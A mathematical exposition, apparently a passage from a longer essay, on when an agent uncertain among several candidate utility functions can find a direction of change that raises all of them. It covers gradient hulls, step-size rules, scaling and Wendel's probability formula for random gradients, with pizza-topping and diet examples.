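If ρ is positive, δ² tends to ρ instead of zero. For example, each gradient could be the sum of a shared part of length √ρ and a private part of length √(1 − ρ), with the private parts perpendicular to the shared part and to each other. Averaging the gradients shrinks the private parts but not the shared part. An agent that moved along the shared part alone would raise every utility at rate √ρ, however many utilities there are.

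If ρ is negative, δ reaches zero at a finite number of utilities k, where ρ = −1/(k − 1). With 11 utilities, this happens when the cosine between each pair is −0.1, an angle of just under 96°. No direction then raises all 11 utilities, even though about 23% of directions raise both utilities in any given pair.

### How far to move

To turn a rate into a gain, the agent needs a limit on how fast the slopes can change. Suppose that between any two points, no gradient changes by more than L times the distance between them. After the agent has moved a distance s along v, the slope of u_i in that direction has fallen by at most Ls. Adding up the slopes over a move of length t gives

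u_i(x + tv) ≥ u_i(x) + t(g_i·v) − Lt²/2.

If v points along w, every rate is at least δ, so every utility changes by at least δt − Lt²/2. Every utility therefore rises if t is below 2δ/L. The guaranteed gain is largest at t = δ/L, where it is δ²/(2L).

In the example with two ideals, L is 2. From (5, 5), where δ is 10, every move along (0, −1) shorter than 10 raises both utilities, and the best guaranteed gain is 100/4 = 25, from a move of length 5. That move ends at (5, 0), where each utility has risen from −50 to −25, so here the guarantee is exact. From (5, 1), δ is only 2 and the guaranteed gain is 1. (δ falls to zero on the Pareto-optimal segment.)

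For k perpendicular gradients of length one, the best guaranteed gain is 1/(2Lk), because δ² is 1/k. With 100 utilities, the guaranteed gain for each is only a hundredth of what the agent could guarantee for one utility alone. If every pair of gradients has the same positive cosine ρ, the guarantee is at least ρ/(2L), however many utilities there are.

The 1/k decline is a worst case, though, and the possible gain can differ a lot between two sets of utilities with the same gradients at the starting point. Suppose u_i = x_i − L|x|²/2, so that movement along any coordinate adds a quadratic penalty to every utility. Starting from the origin, no move raises all k utilities by more than 1/(2Lk). But if u_i = x_i − Lx_i²/2, each utility depends only on its own coordinate, so the agent can set every coordinate to 1/L and raise each utility by 1/(2L), regardless of k. In both cases, δ is 1/√k.

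Using a single L for all the utilities can also be too cautious. Suppose u_1 rises at rate 1 with L = 2, and u_2 rises at rate 100 with L = 200. Combining the smallest rate with the largest L guarantees improvement only for moves shorter than 0.01, but using each utility's own rate and L guarantees that both improve for any move shorter than 1. *A Tight Surrogate-Based Adaptive Step Size for the Multiobjective Conditional Gradient Method* (2026) criticizes an earlier rule based on the largest L for this reason.

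### When the curvature is unknown

An agent that doesn't know L can find a safe step by backtracking, usually with the Armijo test, which compares the actual gain from a trial move with the gain predicted from the gradients. In the method that Fliege and colleagues analyse, the agent first tries moving by w. It accepts the move if every utility rises by at least a fraction β of its predicted gain. Otherwise, it halves the move and tries again.

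From (5, 5), the first trial ends at (5, −5). Based on the gradients, each utility should gain 100, but the actual gain is zero because the move overshoots the best point. The agent halves the move and tries (5, 0), where the predicted gain is 50 and the actual gain is 25. With β = 0.1, each utility needs a gain of only 5, so the agent accepts the move. Fliege and colleagues prove that the halving always stops and that the accepted fraction of w is at least the smaller of (1 − β)/(2L) and 1. Here that lower bound is 0.225, and the agent accepts 0.5.

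Backtracking assumes that the agent can evaluate a trial point without committing to it. The most restrictive utility also determines the step size, which can force very small steps, as Jiang (2026) notes in *Auto-conditioned Gradient Descent Methods for Multiobjective Optimization*. Jiang's method makes no trial moves. It estimates L from the last step by doubling the gap between the predicted and actual gains and dividing by the squared distance moved, and it keeps the largest estimate so far. For the move from (5, 5) to (5, −5), this gives 2 × 100/10² = 2, the correct value.

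In Jiang's tests this took fewer steps and less computing time than backtracking. But the method takes each step before testing whether L was too low, so early steps can lower some utilities. Jiang proves that only finitely many steps can do so. With one choice of settings, there are at most ten such steps when the initial estimate of L is 1,000 times too low. That may be worthwhile in numerical optimisation, but an agent that never accepts a loss on any candidate couldn't use the method.

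### The choice of scale

Multiplying a utility by a positive constant leaves the improving cone the same, but it changes the length of the gradient and so moves the shortest vector in the hull. On the pizza, simply changing the units of u_1 changes the recommended order:

| Units of u_1 (u_2 stays in grams) | Gradients | Direction of w | Grams of mushrooms per gram of pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
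| Grams | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.707, 0.707) | 1 |
| Tenths of a gram | (10, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.100, 0.995) | 10 |
| Kilograms | (0.001, 0) and (0, 1) | (1.000, 0.001) | 0.001 |
| Any, with gradients scaled to length one | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.707, 0.707) | 1 |

The shortest vector favours the utility with the shorter gradient, since that utility needs more movement in its own direction to rise as fast as the other. Schäpermeier, Grimme and Kerschke (2022), in *MOLE*, multiplied one of two objectives by 100 and found that the unscaled one strongly dominated the search. The longer gradient can even lose all influence. If two gradients have lengths 3 and 1 and an angle of 60° between them, the shortest vector in their hull is the shorter gradient itself. Following it raises its own utility at rate 1 and the other at rate 1.5.

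The usual remedy is to divide each gradient by its length. For two utilities, the resulting direction bisects the angle between the gradients. Oliveira and Takahashi (2021), in *An incremental descent method for multi-objective optimization*, show that applying a smooth increasing function to each utility doesn't change this direction, however many utilities there are. They also show that it is the direction farthest from any that leaves some utility unimproved, so it allows the most error in the direction of the move. Yoon, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Chebyshev Center-Based Direction Selection for Multi-Objective Optimization and Training PINNs*, describe it as the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the closed improving cone when the ball's centre must be at distance one from the origin.

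Scaling every gradient to length one is still a choice of scale. It counts the fastest possible rise in each utility at the current point as one unit, so a utility that barely depends on the state gets as much influence as one that depends on it heavily. Near a utility's peak, the gradient shrinks towards zero but its scaled version still has length one, and its direction can reverse when the agent steps over the peak. Schäpermeier and colleagues deal with the sudden change in length by multiplying the resulting move by the geometric mean of the gradients' original lengths, which keeps its direction but shrinks its length smoothly to zero.

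Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, object that gradients of length one treat nearly satisfied objectives the same as those far from satisfied. They instead divide each gradient by the objective's remaining loss. Adding a constant to a loss now changes the weights, so the choice of zero matters. They then apply those weights to the original gradients, which loses the guarantee that every objective improves. At the point (2, 1) in the example with two ideals, the gradients are (−4, −2) and (16, −2) and the losses are 5 and 65. Dividing by the losses gives weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and the weighted sum of the original gradients is (12, −2), a direction that lowers u_1.

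In the paper's own two-dimensional test problem, one loss is zero everywhere on a circle and the other is zero at a single point of that circle. The method came within 0.01 of this shared optimum in 265 steps, compared with 319 when gradients were scaled to length one. Without scaling, the method never reached the optimum. Once it was on the circle, the first loss had almost no gradient and received nearly all the weight, even though the agent could have reduced the second loss by moving along the circle.

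Rules that are unaffected by rescaling a utility can still choose different directions. Hu and colleagues place the shortest-vector rule in a family that also includes maximising the geometric mean of the rates. Rescaling a utility doesn't change the direction that maximises the geometric mean either. Suppose two candidate utilities measure the amount of pepperoni and one measures the amount of mushrooms. With gradients of length one, the shortest-vector rule adds the toppings in equal amounts, because a duplicate gradient doesn't change the hull. Maximising the geometric mean gives pepperoni more weight because two utilities measure it, and adds about 1.4 grams of pepperoni per gram of mushrooms.

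All of these rules also depend on how the agent measures distance between states. Suppose one utility is the amount of pepperoni and the other is the amount of mushroom, and the pizzeria records pepperoni in grams and mushroom in units of ten grams. The geometric mean and the shortest vector with gradients of length one then both add ten times as much mushroom as pepperoni by weight. The improving cone contains the same changes to the pizza in any units. To choose one of those changes, the agent needs an exchange rate, either between utilities or between kinds of movement, and its uncertainty about its utilities doesn't provide one.

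### Raising the lowest utility

Another cautious policy is to maximise the lowest utility. This policy depends on the smallest level of utility rather than the smallest change. At (2, 1), u_1 is −5 and u_2 is −65. Moving one unit towards (10, 0) raises the lowest utility, u_2, to about −49.9, but lowers u_1 to about −9.7. Moving one unit straight down raises both utilities by 1, to −4 and −64. An agent that requires every utility to rise stops there, at (2, 0). An agent that maximises the lowest utility continues to (5, 0), where both utilities are −25.

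The two policies give the same direction if all the utilities are currently equal, because the minimum then rises only if they all rise. Otherwise, for small enough moves, only the utilities tied for lowest affect the minimum, so the others can fall.

Comparing utility levels requires a common zero as well as a common scale. Adding 100 to u_2 would make u_1 the lowest utility at (2, 1) without changing either gradient. *Federated Learning Meets Multi-objective Optimization* (2020) points out that when one model is trained for many users by minimising the worst user's loss, a malicious user can make the training serve them alone by adding a constant to their reported loss or multiplying it by a constant. Adding a constant doesn't change the shortest vector. Multiplying the loss does, but in the unscaled version a user gains influence by making their loss smaller.

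The shortest vector gives more weight to utilities with short gradients. At (2, 1), for example, w = (0, −2) puts a weight of 0.8 on u_1, the utility much closer to its ideal. Attouch and colleagues write that the vector gives more weight to the "weakest" agents, which could be misread as the agents who are worst off.

The same distinction arises in backtracking. In *New Nonlinear Conjugate Gradient Methods with Guaranteed Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*, Berkemeier, Sonntag and Peitz (2024) give a strict test, which every objective must pass, and a weak one, which requires improvement only in the worst value. They expect the weak test to allow longer steps. But even along a direction that initially improves every utility, the weak test can accept a step so long that some utilities end up lower than before.

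## Do more dimensions make such a direction more likely to exist?

Giving the agent another quantity to adjust never removes a common improving direction, because the agent can leave the new quantity alone. It often creates one, because a combination of changes can improve every candidate utility function even when none of the changes does so alone.

Suppose one change raises u_1 by 3 and lowers u_2 by 1, and another lowers u_1 by 1 and raises u_2 by 3. Neither change nor its reverse improves both utilities, but making both changes raises each utility by 2. If only the first change is available, d is 1 and the gradients are 3 and −1. Adding the second makes d equal to 2 and the gradients (3, −1) and (−1, 3). These still conflict, since the angle between them is about 127°, but the direction (1, 1) raises both utilities.

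The two changes can be combined to raise both utilities only if they affect the utilities in different proportions. If the other change lowered u_1 by 6 and raised u_2 by 2, it would have the same effect on the utilities as undoing the original change twice, so no combination of the two would raise both.

In the diet example, the gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) sum to zero, so no change to the pepperoni and mushrooms raises all three utilities. Suppose the agent can also remove cheese. The dieter counts cheese as a topping, and the other two candidate utilities don't depend on it. With grams of cheese removed as a third coordinate, the gradients become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 1). The direction (1, 1, 3), which adds a gram each of pepperoni and mushrooms and removes three grams of cheese, raises every utility by 1.

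That direction has length √11, so each utility rises by 1/√11, or about 0.30, per unit of movement. No direction makes all the utilities rise faster, because weights of 4/11, 4/11 and 3/11 average the gradients to (1, 1, 3)/11, which has length 1/√11. δ has therefore gone from zero to about 0.30.

A new ingredient can help even if it lowers some of the utilities. Only equal weights cancel the original three gradients, so a new quantity fails to help only if its effects on the three utilities add up to zero. Suppose each gram of olives raises u_1 by 5 and lowers u_2 and u_3 by 1. The effects add up to 3, so some direction must raise all three utilities. For example, the agent can add 2 grams of olives and 3 of mushrooms and remove 6 of pepperoni, which raises u_1 by 4 and the other two utilities by 1 each.

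### At least as many dimensions as utilities

Gradients are linearly independent if the only weights that make their weighted sum zero, even allowing negative weights, are all zero. Linearly independent gradients always have a common improving direction, because Gordan's theorem says that one fails to exist only when the gradients cancel under non-negative weights that are not all zero.

Linearly independent gradients also give the agent more freedom than it needs to raise every utility at once. As in the proof of Stiemke's theorem, the possible lists of rates (g_1·v, …, g_k·v) form a linear subspace of k-dimensional space. If this subspace were not the whole space, some non-zero vector (μ_1, …, μ_k) would be perpendicular to all of it. Then μ_1 g_1 + … + μ_k g_k would have a zero inner product with every v, so it would be zero, and the gradients would be dependent. Every list of rates is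 therefore possible, so the agent can raise all the utilities at rate 1, or raise u_1 at rate 7 and keep the others at rate 0.

In d dimensions, at most d gradients can be linearly independent. If k is at most d, the k candidate utilities' gradients usually are independent, since dependence would require one gradient to lie exactly in the lower-dimensional space that the others span. This has probability zero for gradients drawn independently from a continuous distribution. So an agent with no more candidate utilities than dimensions has a common improving direction unless the gradients are specially related, as they are at a Pareto-optimal point or when two candidates are directly opposed.

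### More utilities than dimensions

If k is greater than d, some weights must cancel the gradients, but they may have mixed signs, so a common improving direction can still exist. Its probability depends on where the gradients come from. J. G. Wendel published a formula in 1962 for gradients that satisfy two conditions:

- reversing any of the gradients leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged;
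- any d of them are linearly independent with probability one.

Independent gradients that point in uniformly random directions meet both conditions. If C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n, the probability that a common improving direction exists is

P(k, d) = [C(k−1, 0) + C(k−1, 1) + … + C(k−1, d−1)] / 2^(k−1).

*Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) derives this by counting regions of space. Suppose we know the line each gradient lies along but not which way it points. By symmetry, all 2^k sign choices for the k gradients are equally likely, so we only have to count those that allow a common improving direction.

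The k hyperplanes perpendicular to the lines cut the space into regions. All the directions in a region lie on the same side of each hyperplane, so the region is the improving cone for exactly one choice of signs, the one in which every gradient points to the region's side of its hyperplane. The number of sign choices that allow an improving direction is therefore the number of regions, R(k, d).

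Now add another hyperplane. The k existing ones cut it into R(k, d−1) pieces, since it is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions. Each piece splits one old region in two, so

R(k+1, d) = R(k, d) + R(k, d−1).

In three dimensions, for example, three planes through the origin make 8 regions. They cut a fourth plane into 6 pieces, so four planes make 14 regions. Of the 16 ways to choose the signs of four gradients, 14 allow a direction that improves all four utility functions, which gives a probability of 7/8.

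One hyperplane makes two regions. In one dimension the only hyperplane is the origin, so there are always two regions. From these starting values, the recurrence gives R(k, d) = 2[C(k−1, 0) + … + C(k−1, d−1)], and dividing by 2^k gives Wendel's formula. The count is much older than Wendel's formula. Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit Steiner with the two- and three-dimensional cases in 1826 and Schläfli with the general case.

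For ten random utilities, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Dimensions, d | Probability that a common improving direction exists |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 7 | 91% |
| 8 | 98% |
| 10 | 100% |

With ten utility functions in one dimension, a common improving direction exists only if all ten slopes have the same sign. In eight dimensions, one almost always exists, even though the ten gradients can't be linearly independent.

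Hug and Schneider (2020), in *Threshold phenomena for random cones*, use the recurrence in terms of probabilities:

P(k+1, d) = ½P(k, d) + ½P(k, d−1).

Adding a random utility therefore has the same effect on the probability as tossing a coin and losing a dimension if it lands heads.

### The sharp change at two utilities per dimension

Wendel's formula is also the probability of getting fewer than d heads in k − 1 tosses of a fair coin. Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026) make this connection concrete with a proof in *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*. They show that moving the gradients doesn't change how many sign choices allow a direction that improves every utility function, provided that every d gradients are linearly independent before and after the move. Whenever one sign choice stops allowing such a direction, another starts to. The sign choices can therefore be counted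 using any convenient set of gradients that meets this condition.

One construction uses the gradients g_i = (1, τ_i, τ_i², …, τ_i^(d−1)) for increasing numbers τ_1 to τ_k. A direction v lists the coefficients of a polynomial of degree at most d − 1, and g_i·v is the value of that polynomial at τ_i. When the gradients are given random signs, the agent needs a polynomial with the required sign at each of the k points. A polynomial of degree d − 1 can change sign at most d − 1 times, in whichever gaps between the points we choose. Each of the k − 1 gaps requires a sign change with probability one half, like a fair coin toss. A common improving direction exists if at most d − 1 gaps require one.

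The expected number of heads is about half the number of utilities, k. Fewer than d heads is therefore likely when k is well below 2d and unlikely when k is well above 2d. When k = 2d, the number of tosses is odd, and either the heads or the tails number fewer than d, but not both. These two cases are equally likely, so the probability of fewer than d heads is exactly one half.

The typical deviation from the expected number of heads grows only with the square root of the number of tosses, so the change becomes sharper, relative to d, as d increases:

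| Dimensions, d | k = 1.8d | k = 2d | k = 2.2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 50% | 33% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 99.9999% | 50% | 0.001% |

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a normal approximation for large d and k, which simplifies to Φ((2d − k)/√k), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a million dimensions, the probability falls from about 98% to 2% as the number of utilities rises from 1,997,200 to 2,002,800. Godland, Kabluchko and Thäle (2020), in *Random cones in high dimensions I*, study this range of k in detail. If k = 2d + c√d for a fixed c, the probability approaches Φ(−c/√2) as d grows, instead of zero or one.

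Cover also considers drawing random utilities one at a time until no direction improves them all. The number drawn before this happens has the same distribution as the number of fair coin tosses needed to get d heads, and its mean and median are both 2d.

In the table for ten utilities, the probabilities for three and seven dimensions add up to 100%. *Random Polyhedral Cones* (Kabluchko, 2026) explains such pairs with Gale duality, which matches k gradients in d dimensions with k vectors in k − d dimensions. If a direction has a positive inner product with every matching vector, weighting the original gradients by those inner products makes them sum to zero. Under the conditions on linear independence, exactly one of the two sets therefore has a common improving direction. If the gradients have independent normal entries, the matching vectors can be chosen to have them too, so P(k, d) + P(k,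 k−d) = 1. When k = 2d, both sets have d dimensions, and each has a 50% chance of having a common improving direction.

### Other distributions

Kabluchko and Tarasov stress that the gradients needn't be independent, and *Absorption probabilities of random walks without symmetry or general position* (2026) notes that Wendel's statement already allowed this. The lines the gradients lie along can depend on each other in any way, but given those lines, each gradient must be equally likely to point either way along its line, independently of the others.

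That is still a strong condition, because it means that someone who knew every gradient but one, and the line the last one lies on, could do no better than chance at guessing which way it points along that line. An agent's candidate utilities are usually guesses about the same thing, so their gradients are more likely to agree than this condition implies.

Wagner and Welzl (2001) give a tight upper bound on the probability that the gradient hull contains the origin when the gradients are drawn independently from a single continuous distribution, which need not be symmetric. *The minimum neighborliness of a random polytope* (2023) presents the bound as a generalisation of Wendel's theorem. Symmetric distributions attain the bound, so a common improving direction is least likely to exist under them.

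In one dimension, if each of ten utility functions independently has a positive slope with probability p, all ten slopes have the same sign with probability p^10 + (1−p)^10. This probability is lowest at p = 1/2, where it is 0.2%. At p = 0.7, it is 2.8%.

It matters here that all the gradients come from the same distribution. If half the gradients came from a distribution that favours one direction and half from one that favours the opposite direction, the chance of a common improving direction could be far below Wendel's value. This could happen if someone chose the candidates to represent two sides of a dispute.

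Discrete gradients can also make a common improving direction less likely, because exact coincidences then have positive probability. Suppose every entry is 1 or −1 with equal probability. In two dimensions, two such gradients are exactly opposite a quarter of the time, so no direction improves both, whereas Wendel's formula gives a 100% chance that one exists. In ten dimensions, they are opposite less than 0.1% of the time.

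Tikhomirov (2023) proves in *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* that the error shrinks like this whenever the gradients' entries are independent draws from one symmetric distribution with variance one and light tails. The probability of a common improving direction is then between P(k, d) − 2e^(−cd) and P(k, d), where c is a positive constant that depends only on how light the tails are. The upper limit holds for any independent symmetric gradients.

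If the agent only wants a direction that lowers none of the utilities, discreteness helps instead. Tikhomirov shows that such a non-zero direction exists with probability at least P(k, d). In the example with two opposite gradients in two dimensions, the agent could move at right angles to both, though this would leave both utilities unchanged to first order.

### How the guaranteed rate grows

Wendel's formula gives the chance that δ is positive, but not how large it is. For random gradients in many dimensions, the size of δ follows from work on a simple neural network called a perceptron. A perceptron sorts patterns into two classes by the sign of a weighted sum, so each pattern it has to classify correctly imposes one linear inequality on the weights. Gardner calculated how many random patterns a perceptron with d weights can store if every inequality must hold with a margin κ. With gradients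 in place of patterns and a direction of length one in place of the weights, the largest possible ratio of utilities to dimensions is

k/d = 1/f(κ),

where f(κ) is the expected value of (z + κ)² for a standard normal z, counting values of z below −κ as zero. At κ = 0, f is 1/2 and the ratio is 2, as in Wendel's formula.

Gardner used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but mathematicians later proved the formula. *Another look at the Gardner problem* (Stojnic, 2013) gives a simpler proof for gradients with independent standard normal entries. These gradients have length about √d, so if we scale them to length one, δ is about κ/√d.

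For 10,000 random gradients of length one, this gives:

| Dimensions, d | δ |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | about 0 |
| 6,000 | 0.0015 |
| 10,000 | 0.0047 |
| 20,000 | 0.0073 |
| 100,000 | 0.0095 |
| Limit | 0.0100 |

Between 5,000 and 6,000 dimensions, the probability that a common improving direction exists rises from 50% to nearly 100%, but δ is still small at 6,000. It triples by 10,000 dimensions, which increases the guaranteed gain δ²/(2L) about tenfold. Near the threshold, κ is roughly 0.31 times the gap between k/d and 2, so an agent with 1.99 utilities per dimension almost certainly has a common improving direction but can gain little by moving along it.

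The benefit of extra dimensions also levels off. When d is a few times larger than k, δ is close to √(1/k − 1/d), which approaches 1/√k as d grows. This limit is the value of δ for perpendicular gradients, and random gradients are nearly perpendicular when d is very large.

Agreement between utilities raises the limit of two utilities per dimension. If all the gradients have a shared part, as in the earlier example where every pair has a positive cosine, the limit disappears. Stojnic also analyses a mixed case from Gardner's work, where the shared part is reversed for a minority of the gradients. If one in ten is reversed, the formula gives a threshold of about 3.9 utilities per dimension. The agent can move slightly in the direction the majority shares and use the other dimensions to make sure the minority's utilities also improve.

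### Which dimensions count

Real gradients are not random draws, and the number of quantities an agent can adjust can greatly overstate how many dimensions affect the utilities. Suppose an agent can vary a thousand ingredients, but all ten candidate utilities depend only on the pizza's cost, weight and saltiness. Every utility's gradient is then a combination of those three features' gradients, so the dimension in Wendel's formula should be three, not a thousand. If the ten utilities weigh the features in random and symmetric ways, the probability that a common improving direction exists is 9%. Using a thousand dimensions would give 100%.

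Constraints can make such a direction less likely to exist. Cover shows that requiring the separating surface to pass through m given points lowers the relevant dimension by m, as long as the remaining vectors stay in general position. For the agent, each equation that a direction must satisfy, such as a fixed total weight, removes one dimension. Three such equations would lower the probability for ten utilities in eight dimensions from 98% to 50%.

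A limit that the agent has reached, such as a maximum amount of pepperoni, rules out only half of all directions. In a random problem, it affects the probability as one more utility would. With three limits, the probability that an allowed direction improves all ten utilities in eight dimensions is 81%. Tikhomirov's corollary applies the same count to linear programs, which maximise a linear function subject to linear inequalities. With k random inequalities in d dimensions, the function can increase forever with probability P(k+1, d).

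But the limits an agent reaches are not random, because it has usually reached them by moving in a direction that at least one candidate utility favoured. They therefore tend to block changes that some candidate favours. The gradients at the agent's current state also depend on its earlier moves. If it has already made most of the available improvements that every candidate shares, the gradients may nearly cancel, however many dimensions there are.

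Even when Wendel's conditions hold exactly, a common improving direction may be of little use. Suppose ten gradients of length one in eight dimensions all lie within 1° of the same line, and each is equally likely to point either way along it. A common improving direction exists with probability 98%, the same as for gradients scattered in all directions. But unless all ten point the same way, two of them are at least 178° apart. The average of those two has length at most 0.018, so δ is at most 0.018. The improving cone is usually small too, since Cover and Efron's results imply that, when the cone exists, it contains on average only 1 in 1,004 of all directions.

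The same problem arises when a new dimension barely affects the utilities. If the dieter in the earlier example gained only 0.01 from each gram of cheese removed, the gradients would still be linearly independent. But the agent would have to remove 300 grams of cheese for each gram of pepperoni and mushrooms it added, and δ would be about 0.003 instead of 0.30.

Adding a dimension that affects none of the utilities can't create a direction that improves them all. The opposite gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0) become (1, 0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0, 0) with two such dimensions, and they stay opposite however many are added. Similarly, if ten people divide a fixed sum of money and each cares only about their own share, their gradients sum to zero. Letting them also choose the currency, the date and the method of payment makes no difference unless one of those choices changes the total.

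## How quickly do random directions stop qualifying as utilities are added?

Even when some direction improves every candidate utility, a direction chosen at random may almost never do so. For example, if twenty utilities have gradients of length one that are all perpendicular to each other, moving along the average of the gradients raises every utility at a rate of 0.22, but a random direction has only a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of raising all twenty.

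The qualifying share is the fraction of uniformly random directions that raise every candidate utility. It matters most to an agent that can try a small change and observe how each utility changes, but can't calculate gradients. If the share is 1%, the agent needs 100 trials on average to find a qualifying direction.

### Random directions as normal variables

The agent can pick a uniformly random direction v by drawing each of its d coordinates from a standard normal distribution. All directions are equally likely under this distribution, and the length of v doesn't matter because only the signs of the rates count. If each gradient g_i has length one, the rate g_i·v is a standard normal variable, and its correlation with another rate g_j·v is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. So the qualifying share is the probability that k jointly normal variables with these correlations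 are all positive, which is called an orthant probability.

*Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime* (Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney, 2020) uses the same probability to measure the fraction of linear classifiers that label every training example correctly. Each example rules out half of all classifiers, just as each candidate utility rules out half of all directions.

The number of dimensions affects the share only through the angles. Giving the agent a thousand more quantities that affect none of the utilities, for example, leaves the angles and therefore the share unchanged.

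### Two or three utilities

With two utilities, the share of directions that raise both is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π, where ρ is the cosine of the angle θ between the gradients. This is Sheppard's formula, and it equals the earlier result, (π−θ)/2π.

With three, the share p follows from the shares s_12, s_13 and s_23 that raise each pair. Reversing a direction that raises all three utilities gives one that lowers all three, so a share 1 − p raises at least one. Adding up the three single shares of 1/2, subtracting the pairs and adding back p must give the same number:

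1 − p = 3/2 − (s_12 + s_13 + s_23) + p, so p = (s_12 + s_13 + s_23 − 1/2)/2.

With Sheppard's formula for each pair, this becomes

p = 1/8 + (arcsin ρ_12 + arcsin ρ_13 + arcsin ρ_23)/4π,

a formula that *On the 100% Rule of Linear Programming* (2026) traces to a 1953 paper by David.

In the diet example, the pairs had shares of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. These add up to 1/2, so p is zero, as it should be. When the agent could also remove cheese, the gradients became (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 1). The third gradient has a cosine of −0.577 with each of the others, which makes p 2.7%. If the dieter gains only 0.01 from each gram of cheese removed, some directions still improve every utility, but only about one in 250,000.

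The same argument fails for four utilities, because p then appears with the same sign on both sides and cancels. *Orthant Probabilities and the Attainment of Maxima on a Vertex* (Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo, 2020) states that no general closed formula is known for four or more variables.

### When the gradients agree

If the gradients of all k utilities are perpendicular, the rates at which a random direction changes the utilities are independent, and each is positive half the time. The share of directions that improve every utility is therefore 2^(−k), so each new utility halves it.

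The share of directions that raise every utility falls far more slowly when the gradients all make angles of 60° with each other (a cosine of 1/2) than when they are perpendicular. For k utilities, such gradients can be drawn from one point to each of k others, with all k + 1 points the same distance apart, which is possible in k dimensions. Pinasco and colleagues note that these lines meet at 60°. A direction v raises every utility exactly when the starting point is the lowest of the k + 1 points as measured along v. By symmetry, each point is equally likely to be the lowest, so the share is exactly 1/(k + 1). With ten utilities that is 9.1%, compared with 0.1% for perpendicular gradients.

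For any other common cosine ρ between 0 and 1, each rate has the same distribution as √ρ Z + √(1−ρ) Z_i, where Z is a standard normal variable that all the rates share and each Z_i is an independent one. Once Z is known, the rates are independent, and each is positive with probability Φ(aZ), where a = √(ρ/(1−ρ)) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is therefore the average of Φ(aZ)^k over Z, an identity that Pinasco and colleagues credit to Steck. It gives these values:

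| Number of utilities, k | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 29% | 33% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.7% | 9.1% | 20% |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.011% | 1.0% | 8.0% |

The shared part causes the difference. When Z happens to be large, all the rates are likely to be positive together. When the gradients are perpendicular, each utility's rate has to turn out positive independently of the others.

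Theisen and colleagues prove a formula for large k. With s = (1−ρ)/ρ, the share approaches

√s · Γ(s) · (4π ln k)^((s−1)/2) · k^(−s),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The last factor matters most. The share falls roughly as 1/k³ if ρ is 0.25, as 1/k if ρ is 0.5 and as the inverse cube root of k if ρ is 0.75. Pinasco and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds with the same power of k. The logarithm makes the formula slow to become accurate, though. For 100 utilities with ρ = 0.25, it gives 0.020%, almost twice the correct value.

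Theisen and colleagues also calculate the chance that a direction that has already raised k utilities will raise one more. For large k, it is about 1 − s/k. If ρ is 0.5, the exact chance is (k+1)/(k+2), so a direction that has raised 100 utilities raises the next with probability 99%. If the gradients are perpendicular, the chance stays at 50% however many utilities the direction has raised. An agent that suspects it has left some candidates off its list therefore has more reason to trust a long run of successes when the candidates agree.

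### Bounds for unequal angles

Real candidate utilities won't all have the same cosine with each other. Increasing any of these cosines never reduces the share of random directions that qualify, by Slepian's inequality, which *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026) states in the form needed here. For ten utilities with cosines between 0.25 and 0.5, the share is therefore between 2.7% and 9.1%. For k utilities with no negative cosines, the share is at least 2^(−k).

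The same paper covers a case in which some of the angles are unknown. Suppose an agent has a best guess at the right gradient and three alternatives, each within 30° of the guess, but doesn't know the angles between the alternatives. At least 28.6% of directions raise all four utilities however the alternatives are arranged, and the share is smallest when they are spread evenly around the guess. The paper also proves the corresponding result for four and five alternatives.

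But Slepian's inequality can't compare two sets of gradients if the first has larger cosines for some pairs and smaller ones for others. Mulgund (2026), in *Stochastic Domination of Gaussian Maxima*, met this difficulty when studying how to choose signals that a receiver can best tell apart through noise, a problem that goes back to Shannon. Mulgund solved it by replacing the comparison of individual cosines with one condition on the whole set.

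Suppose every gradient has length one, and let D be the distance from the origin to the gradients' affine hull, the set of their weighted averages with positive or negative weights that sum to one. If D is at least 1/√k, its value for perpendicular gradients, the share of directions that improve all k utilities is at least 2^(−k), with equality only if the gradients are perpendicular. This condition can hold even when some of the cosines between gradients are negative.

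Bakshi (2026), in *On the Approximability of Boolean Max-k-CSP*, extended Mulgund's method to sets that fail this condition, in order to improve an algorithm that chooses true-or-false values to satisfy as many constraints as possible. If R is the matrix of cosines and 1 is a column of k ones, then

share ≥ 2^(−k) exp((k − 1ᵀR⁻¹1)/π).

The formula requires linearly independent gradients, since otherwise R has no inverse. The sum of all the entries of R⁻¹, 1ᵀR⁻¹1, equals 1/D². To see this, let λ be a column of weights that sum to one. The weighted average of the gradients has squared length λᵀRλ. At the minimum, Lagrange's method gives Rλ = μ1 for some number μ, so λ = μR⁻¹1. Because the weights sum to one, μ = 1/(1ᵀR⁻¹1). The smallest squared length is therefore D² = λᵀRλ = μλᵀ1 = μ = 1/(1ᵀR⁻¹1).

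The equation Rλ = μ1 also means that the nearest point of the affine hull has the same inner product with every gradient. All the gradients therefore make the same angle with a common axis, and D is the cosine of that angle. If no weight is negative, the nearest point also lies in the gradient hull, and D equals the guaranteed rate δ for gradients of length one.

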